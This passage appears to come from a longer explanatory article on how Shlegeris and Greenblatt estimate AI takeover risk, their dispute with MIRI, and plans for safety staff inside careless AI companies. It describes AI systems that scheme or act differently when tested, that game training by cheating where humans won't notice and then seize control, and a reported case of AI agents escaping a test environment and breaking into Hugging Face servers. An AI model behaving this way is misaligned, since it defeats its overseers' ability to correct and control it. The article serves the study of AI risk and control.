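Shlegeris regretted the talk's tone, which he now found "way too blasé". He called a 10–20% risk totally unacceptable for labs to impose on the world, and not worth taking to get the benefits of AGI a decade sooner. He had lost sight of this partly because his own estimate of existential risk "used to be way higher", so 10–20% felt low. He also spent a lot of time arguing with people more pessimistic than he was, and saw his job as making the best of whatever situation developers were in, while others worked on preventing it. Conversations with Greenblatt and with Beth Barnes, who was working on safety standards for AI labs, changed his mind. He now presented the plan as one for developers already in dire circumstances because society had failed to coordinate.

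He had also become more hopeful that labs could be much more careful, and thought it plausible that people worried about takeover should aim for an overall risk of about 1%. One way to reach that was to slow down at the end, automating research over a decade instead of having explosive growth within a year. The other was to have much better arguments that a system is safe, based either on tools that show what is happening inside it or on methods expected, on theoretical grounds, to keep working as AI grows more powerful.

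Both take time, which Magma is assumed not to have. A company that spends ten years on a transition its rivals can make in one only trades accident risk for inaction risk. Getting to 1% therefore seems to require agreement among developers or governments, the thing Shlegeris was most pessimistic about in 2020.

### The dispute with MIRI in 2025

In a 2025 interview, Shlegeris said that the risk looked plausibly lower than it had ten years earlier, but that he expected less effort to go into preventing it. He gave his next estimate in an argument with MIRI, his former employer. MIRI's *The Problem*, which appeared on LessWrong in August 2025, argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

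The argument began over how quickly AI would go from matching people to far surpassing them. Someone defending the piece offered to reword a passage to allow "a handful of years" for this. Shlegeris replied in the comments that the change would substantially complicate the case for takeover. If AI systems about as good as humans at programming, machine learning research and computer security existed for several years before anything wildly superhuman, he argued, the danger would be much more obvious by the time superintelligence arrived. People could use the human-level systems for alignment research, study them to find out when serious misalignment appears, and give them jobs they wouldn't trust to a superintelligence. He thought people could probably control these systems even if they were misaligned.

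Asked whether a three-year window would change the conclusion, Shlegeris said it made takeover look about three times less likely. His own estimate was 35%, which he described as not that different from MIRI's bottom line. Dividing a near-certain probability by three gives about a third, so the three-year window could explain most of the difference between his estimate and MIRI's.

An editor of *The Problem* replied that nobody can confidently predict much about those years. To the editor, the hopeful scenarios, such as a breakthrough in reading models' internals or a pause just before superintelligence, seemed wild and likely to fail together, so adding up their small chances gave little comfort. The editor also argued that a short piece for newcomers didn't need to separate two cases that probably end the same way. Shlegeris said the omission would be wrong even if nobody was saved because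 of the window. He argued that someone who expects an invasion of the United States, but doesn't know on which coast, shouldn't describe a landing in the east, because readers then can't assess the argument properly.

Yudkowsky addressed the substance with an analogy to raising a dragon in a city. He wrote that however much its keepers learn while it is small, they will at some point face an animal that can burn the city down, and what they learned has to carry over on the first try. He said this is true whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up.

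Shlegeris agreed that the risk could never be zero but said this didn't show that failure was likely. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. He thought the outcome depended on how the capability level at which AI systems start wanting to take over compares with the level at which they could succeed. If they start plotting long before they could win, researchers can catch them and find out which remedies work. If they become far more capable than humans long before they start plotting, people will have very capable help that isn't hostile. The worst case is when the two levels nearly coincide, and he saw no strong argument that they would. He called his reasoning plausible but not very robust.

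Yudkowsky replied by supposing that two dozen things change between AI that is too weak to kill everyone and AI that can. Careful researchers notice 12 early and imagine another six. If the six that nobody foresaw then make a third of their solutions fail, everyone dies. One commenter objected that this assumes every solution is necessary. With several independent monitors, any one of which can raise the alarm, it might be enough for two thirds of them to work. Shlegeris questioned the figure of two dozen, because machine learning doesn't normally change so abruptly in so many ways.

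Another commenter gave what seems to be the best version of Yudkowsky's point. Engineers test a satellite on the ground and accept that space is a little different. But an AI may know whether it has a real opportunity to take over (the King Lear problem again), as if the satellite ran different software in testing and in orbit. Shlegeris largely accepted this, agreeing that if AI systems are working against their developers, whether anyone sees the problem is closely tied to whether the takeover will succeed. He wanted to be confident before that point that they weren't hostile, and hoped to gain that confidence by practising on weaker systems.

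Gradual progress may give people time to study misalignment in weak systems, or may give them very capable AI help that isn't hostile, but developers still have to use these opportunities. Shlegeris argued only that such opportunities could exist. He conceded that what AI companies actually do "will probably be wildly more reckless" than the process he was defending. Judging by how often he returns to this point, it is largely why his estimate is still as high as 35%.

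In September 2025 he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book-length version of MIRI's case. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* calls the book's first two parts the best available explanation of misalignment risk for a general audience. He recommended the book to lay readers even though it hadn't persuaded him. It left out counterarguments he thought crucial and often shifted from the claim that building superintelligence with today's techniques would kill everyone to the claim that building it at all would.

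### What 35% covers

Shlegeris used to assume that the future would be very good if AI didn't kill everyone. By his 2025 podcast with Greenblatt, he no longer did, mainly because he had thought about what different nations are likely to want. He considered takeover a smaller source of uncertainty about the future than what humans would decide to do with it if they stayed in control. Greenblatt put the chance of misaligned takeover at 35% and the chance of any catastrophic failure, including a power grab by people who do terrible things, at 50%. Shlegeris's 35%, like Greenblatt's, leaves out disasters that humans cause while still in charge.

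He repeated the number in 2026, when a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked him for the probability of human extinction in the next ten years. He replied that the chance of AI takeover in that time was "like 35%", and that takeover was the main reason he expected massive human deaths in the next decade. He mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow a takeover. Greenblatt expected about half of all living people to die and put the chance of literal extinction within 300 years at around 25%. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives roughly a 9% chance of a takeover in the next decade that leads to extinction. In 2019 he had been unsure whether to bet on extinction within a century, so he seems to have become considerably less worried about extinction in particular, although the periods don't match.

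His new takeover estimate also gives some indication of his timelines. He gave no date for AGI and declined to estimate the time from weak AGI to superintelligence on the commenter's definitions, saying only that his views were close to a model published by the forecasting group AI Futures. But AI can't take over until it is capable of doing so. If he thought such AI would take over half the time, a 35% risk by 2036 would imply a 70% chance that it exists by then. If he thought takeover was less likely, the implied chance would be higher. In 2020 he had given about even odds of AI by 2040.

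His estimate is high even among people who work on these risks. The exchange appeared below the results of a February 2026 survey of 59 people at a meeting on existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25% for the whole period up to 2100.

### Greenblatt's estimate in 2026

Greenblatt gave a very similar number in August 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him for the chance of takeover by 2040: "maybe around 35 or 40%". Shlegeris's ten years end about four years earlier, but neither man expects the risk to be the same every year. Greenblatt thought the situation would most likely become "really, really crazy" in about three years, and if most of the danger falls around then, the two estimates are practically the same. At a constant yearly risk, Shlegeris's 35% over ten years would become about 45% over 14, which would make him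 slightly more pessimistic than Greenblatt.

Greenblatt's main story starts from the weak evaluation that Shlegeris described in 2023. AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. Their work is excellent when it is easy to check, but they are sloppy at the subtle parts of making AI safe. Because training punishes only the cheating that humans catch and rewards the rest, the systems learn to pursue high scores by any means that humans won't notice. Companies patch each incident without fixing the cause. Eventually the systems are in charge of so much that seizing control becomes a more reliable way to score well than doing the work.

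Patel objected that AI would cause smaller disasters long before this, perhaps killing a thousand people to raise a company's quarterly profits, and that society would then insist on a real solution. Greenblatt thought that was possible. But he could also imagine the United States and China recognising the problem and carrying on because each feared the other, or companies training away the visible incidents and wrongly believing they had solved it. He could easily picture a situation that was "totally manageable but brutally mismanaged". Patel ended the conversation more worried about cheating but still not convinced that takeover was very likely. Greenblatt said that he might be getting a good deal of it wrong.

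The match between the two numbers is only weak evidence for either, because Shlegeris and Greenblatt have worked together since late 2021, and Shlegeris credits Greenblatt with helping to change his mind about the 2023 plan.

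## Planning for companies that make little effort

Much of Shlegeris's 35% comes from his expectation that AI companies will do less to prevent a takeover than they could. In January 2025 he published *Ten people on the inside*, a short post about what a handful of worried employees could do at such a company. He developed many of its ideas in conversation with Greenblatt. The company in the post pays lip service to AI risk in general but doesn't take misalignment, and perhaps especially scheming, very seriously. His 2023 talk had imagined a company that took the risk seriously and wanted a plan.

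Shlegeris worried that safety researchers planned too much for hopeful scenarios, in which a responsible developer has a substantial lead. He thought it pretty likely that, if powerful AI comes soon, at least some of the competing companies would have little political will, meaning willingness to make sacrifices to reduce the risk, and that good planning could substantially improve the outcome at those companies. One commenter agreed that safety techniques help only if someone deploys them in time. Another warned against planning only for the typical future, because plans differ so much in how useful they might be that the best one to work on could be one that helps in only a minority of futures.

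### Four levels of caution

The post distinguishes four situations. In the first, the most careful developers work to a "safety case" standard, which calls for a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Shlegeris usually takes this to mean the developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% if the model tries pretty hard to subvert the safety measures. If every developer worked like this, the overall risk from AI would be minimal, but he thinks competition makes it pretty likely that they won't.

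The two percentages are compatible only if the model probably won't try to escape. If a model escapes only when it tries hard, the chance that it tries must be under 20% for a 5% chance of success to keep the overall risk under 1%. A developer who thinks the model is as likely as not to try would have to keep the chance of success under 2%.

A "rushed reasonable developer" wants to be careful but is in a huge hurry, so it implements safety measures less thoroughly and can't err on the side of caution. A "rushed unreasonable developer" is bad at implementing safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. The ten people work for this second kind of company.

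In an "existential war", the developer is fighting an enemy, which might be a hostile nation or other AI systems, and considers losing to that enemy as bad as losing to AI. Shlegeris says such a developer should be much more aggressive. If defeat and takeover are equally bad, using AI in a way that raises the risk of takeover by 20 percentage points makes sense whenever it lowers the risk of defeat by more than 20 points. This situation differs in kind from the other three because even a very careful developer could end up in it.

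Recent events suggest that the safety case standard is a long way off. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. This may not be an escape in Shlegeris's sense, because the agents were looking for information for a task they had been working on and were being tested rather than deployed. But a company that kept such risks below 1% would have to be very unlucky for this to happen.

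### What the ten people can do

Shlegeris imagines the company as a "do-ocracy", where people who want something done can mostly just do it. The ten therefore have some freedom, but they have little influence and must be careful. All they can do is make it easier for the company to let them carry on than to fire them.

This limits them to measures that need little computing power, since Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's. The team can build something as complicated as it likes for its own use, but anything that affects other employees' work has to be simple and very easy to comply with, because the company will drop whatever gets in their way. In 2020 Shlegeris had argued that developers would probably adopt a solution if it was cheap and easy, but this company would adopt no other kind.

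The ten have the same three tasks that a responsible developer would have:

- Collect concrete evidence of risk, so that the company and others become more willing to act.
- Put safety measures in place that make it less likely that the AI escapes or causes some other big problem.
- Do alignment research, aiming for a model that people can be as comfortable as possible deferring to.

Collecting evidence could help with the other two, because a frightened company might give the team more staff and computing power. One commenter said that a very irresponsible developer might stop employees from publishing such evidence, or even from looking for it, but might also distrust evidence from elsewhere. The commenter didn't know how to reconcile these points. Another suggested whistleblowing and anonymous leaks. A third thought that safety measures and alignment research might both be too ambitious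 in a situation this bad, in which case the team could at least try to prevent exceptionally bad failures.

Shlegeris expects far more people to worry about catastrophe outside the company than inside it, so he wants outsiders to do work that the ten insiders can use. What they should do depends on who else is building powerful AI.

If the irresponsible company is the clear leader, Shlegeris suggests that more careful companies behind it should perhaps prioritise safety research that the leader can adopt, even over making their own AI safer. This requires them to recognise that they are behind. One commenter found it very hard to imagine a company yielding to a leader it considered irresponsible. The commenter also noted that companies keep important information about their systems private, so a rival may not know who is ahead, and suggested that companies look for ways to prove a lead without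 revealing how they got it.

If several companies are about equally advanced and only some are irresponsible, employees of an irresponsible one should concentrate on stopping it from causing a catastrophe. They can leave research that benefits everyone to people at the other companies, who have equally good AI to do it with.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose there are five companies, four with a 1% chance of letting an AI escape and one with a 30% chance, all independent. The total chance of at least one escape is about 33%. If the four careful companies eliminated their risk, the total would fall only to 30%. If ten people at the careless company cut its risk from 30% to 20%, the total would fall to 23%. This assumes that ten people at a careless company can achieve a reduction of that size, which several commenters doubted.

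### Doubts about the ten

The most damaging objection came from Rohin Shah, Shlegeris's fellow guest on the 2020 podcast and now a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Shah wrote that there were "approximately zero useful things" that don't make somebody's work harder. He thought Shlegeris was vastly underestimating how complicated AI companies and their production systems are. Another commenter agreed, saying that people at these companies move on once something barely works, so anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

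Someone replied that Shah was generalising too much from Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mostly deal with AI the company uses internally. Shah had already conceded part of this, since he thought the team could monitor internal use after the fact without disturbing colleagues too much, especially if the same work gave the company analysis it wanted. Someone else suggested measures that improve the product, for example by catching users' attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

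These replies show that part of the plan can work. The ten can probably monitor what the company's AI does, and they can add protections that pay for themselves. But monitoring after the fact may be too late to stop an AI that needs only one chance, and the company might well have built the protections that customers want even without the ten.

The argument over computing power turned out to matter less. The obvious starting point is 1%, since the team would be ten of about 1,000 researchers. The commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise this to 3%, probably Greenblatt, argued that much of what the ten wanted would be obviously reasonable on several grounds, so they could get more than their share of the headcount. Shah would instead lower it to perhaps 0.3%. He argued that safety teams aren't heavy users of computing power, and that their work should be less useful to the company than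 other researchers' work, because otherwise those researchers would already be doing it.

For a hypothetical company with 100,000 AI chips and 1,000 researchers, the three figures work out as follows:

| Share of computing power | Chips for the team | Chips per team member |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,000 | 300 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.3% | 300 | 30 |

At 3%, each of the ten has three times the company average. The other 990 researchers have about 98 chips each instead of 100, so they would barely notice. But someone in charge still has to decide to give people working on a problem the company doesn't care about three times as much as everyone else. One commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its "superalignment" team, which was meant to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the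 time, spread over four years, and by the commenter's account later withdrew the promise. Even a constant supply equal to 20% of a company's current chips would fall below 3% of the total once the company had about seven times as many.

So 3% looks too high for a company this careless. Shah himself said the number wasn't very important to him, because people could do useful safety work with 0.3%. In the example, 0.3% is still 300 chips, or about 2.6 million chip-hours a year.

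Shah was more concerned about who the ten would be. He could imagine a really well-selected group getting something done, but thought ten randomly chosen safety researchers probably wouldn't accomplish much. Someone who replied agreed that some of them would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which is unusual among AI safety people but not unknown. Shlegeris himself claimed that ten people could substantially reduce the risk if they were really thoughtful about it. Judging by the thread, they would also have to be good at office politics, which nothing in the scenario makes likely.

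One commenter listed other ways the company could shut the team out. It might restrict information so tightly that the ten had to persuade someone on every risky project to do the checking for them. It might decide that people worried about misalignment always cause trouble, and stop hiring them. Or AI might automate so much of the work that a small trusted group could run the most important project in secret. Shah replied that companies with more than 1,000 people have poor information flow by default and must work to improve it. He had already counted pestering colleagues for information as one of the burdens.

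The possibility of a secret project seems the most serious of these, because it gets worse as AI improves. The ten have some freedom only because the company needs its employees, and it will need them less as the danger grows.

Shlegeris's assumption that a company would find it easier to tolerate the ten than to fire them has also been partly tested. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan reports that OpenAI accused them of violating its policies on sensitive information and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

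Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and that OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. OpenAI has many more than ten safety staff, and the two sides disagree about what happened, so the case doesn't show that companies will fire people for quiet internal work. But on either account the dispute was over information, and Shlegeris's plan depends on cooperation between insiders and outsiders. A company may find it easier to tolerate an employee who only runs safety measures than one who talks to people elsewhere.

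### Whether to stay or leave

A reader asked whether the post implied that fewer safety researchers should quit in protest. Shlegeris replied that he had talked to many people who had left leading AI companies because they thought the companies weren't cautious enough. He said most hadn't criticised their former employers in public and had left mainly because they found the work very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. He usually advised such people to stay if the company had very few safety staff, though his advice also depended on their skills.

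He made an exception for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He expected many people there to try to implement reasonable safety measures, so one more would add much less. Working there could still make sense, especially for someone doing research that other companies could use. His advice therefore depends on how many people would be left to do the job, since one departure removes a tenth of a group of ten but half a percent of a group of 200.

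Others in the thread disagreed about how many people had left in protest. One guessed one or two, while another counted about six who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. A former OpenAI employee said that distrust of the leadership, but not bad safety policies, had been a significant reason for leaving.

A better objection was that people who quit know more than outsiders about what they could have achieved. If they concluded that they couldn't make the company safer, their departures count against the whole scenario. But if Shlegeris is right about why most of them left, many were judging where they could do the best research, not whether they could have got simple measures adopted by staying in a job they disliked.

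The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public doesn't have. But he argued that safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the goal of releasing the next model.

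He also warned against motivated reasoning, which he said had kept him from facing the dangers of his own research for years. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, on colleagues who accept that the race is happening and simply try to do their own work as safely as they can. Coxon called this a kind of fatalism, and his account of those colleagues also fairly describes what Shlegeris wants the ten to do.

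Shlegeris doesn't seem to have answered Bengio in news coverage. Shlegeris's 2025 advice addresses only part of Bengio's case, because it compares the safety work someone can do inside a company with what the same person could do elsewhere. Bengio also worries that staff who stay speed up the race. Shlegeris doesn't consider this harm, which could be large for a researcher whose work makes models easier to sell. Bengio doesn't address what happens at a company once everyone who prioritises safety has left. If that company is leading the race, the people still there will decide how carefully to handle the most dangerous systems.

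Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that won't scheme. He wrote that it and similar groups lack "time, and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. Whether moving there does more good than staying depends on LawZero's ability to produce something the leading companies will adopt, or to build a competitive system itself, before one of those companies loses control of its AI.

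Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team a few weeks earlier to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly through luck. His move fits Shlegeris's exception, since Anthropic could spare him more easily than a company with ten safety staff could, but his reasons fit it less well because he saw the problem as industry-wide, Anthropic included.

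Public resignations can also draw attention to AI risk, which quiet departures can't. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge in public attention to AI risk after Coxon announced his resignation on 9 September. His resignation wasn't the only cause, because the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown around the same time and added to the surge. Still, such attention may create political will, which is one of the things the ten are supposed to be working towards. Resigning publicly works best for people whose departure is news, and it may work less well each time.

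### Greenblatt's ranking by political will

That October, Greenblatt (2025) placed the scenario with the ten people in a wider scheme in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. He ranked five scenarios, one more than the title lists, by how much political will there is and how much time this allows for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
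| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years, with a slow and controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | Its lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside the company | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Next to nothing |

The ten people belong in Plan D, where their job is to do what research they can and prepare for a "handoff", in which AI systems take over the work of making later systems safe. They want the handoff to be at least plausibly safe, which is much the same as Shlegeris's aim of a model that people are comfortable deferring to. In Plan C, a company uses its lead for the same purpose but still has to hurry, like the rushed reasonable developer. In Plan E there is no such team, and the priority is to create political will.

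Greenblatt estimated the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, so he thought the amount of effort people make could change the risk more than tenfold. Even 7% is well above the 1% that Shlegeris suggested as a goal in 2023, although Plan A's slow takeoff resembles one of his two routes to that goal.

Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies were critical to both. Plan A may be the safest, which limits how much refining it can reduce risk. If Plan A had a 20% chance of happening, removing all of its remaining risk would lower the overall risk by only 1.4 percentage points. Making Plan A more likely would help far more. Shifting 10 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 6.8 points. The case for focusing on C and D therefore depends on political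 will being hard to change.

Greenblatt has also worked on a more hopeful scenario. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed scenario also called "Plan A", and *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* names him among the people behind it. *Introducing Plan A* presents it as a wish list rather than a prediction. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough roadmap for a responsible company in a Plan C scenario.

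His ranking also helps explain the disagreement about leaving. In Plan D, a few employees are the only protection, so Shlegeris's advice to stay makes sense. If they can't get the company to adopt even measures that take little effort, it is in Plan E, and a safety researcher there may do more good by resigning and telling the public why.
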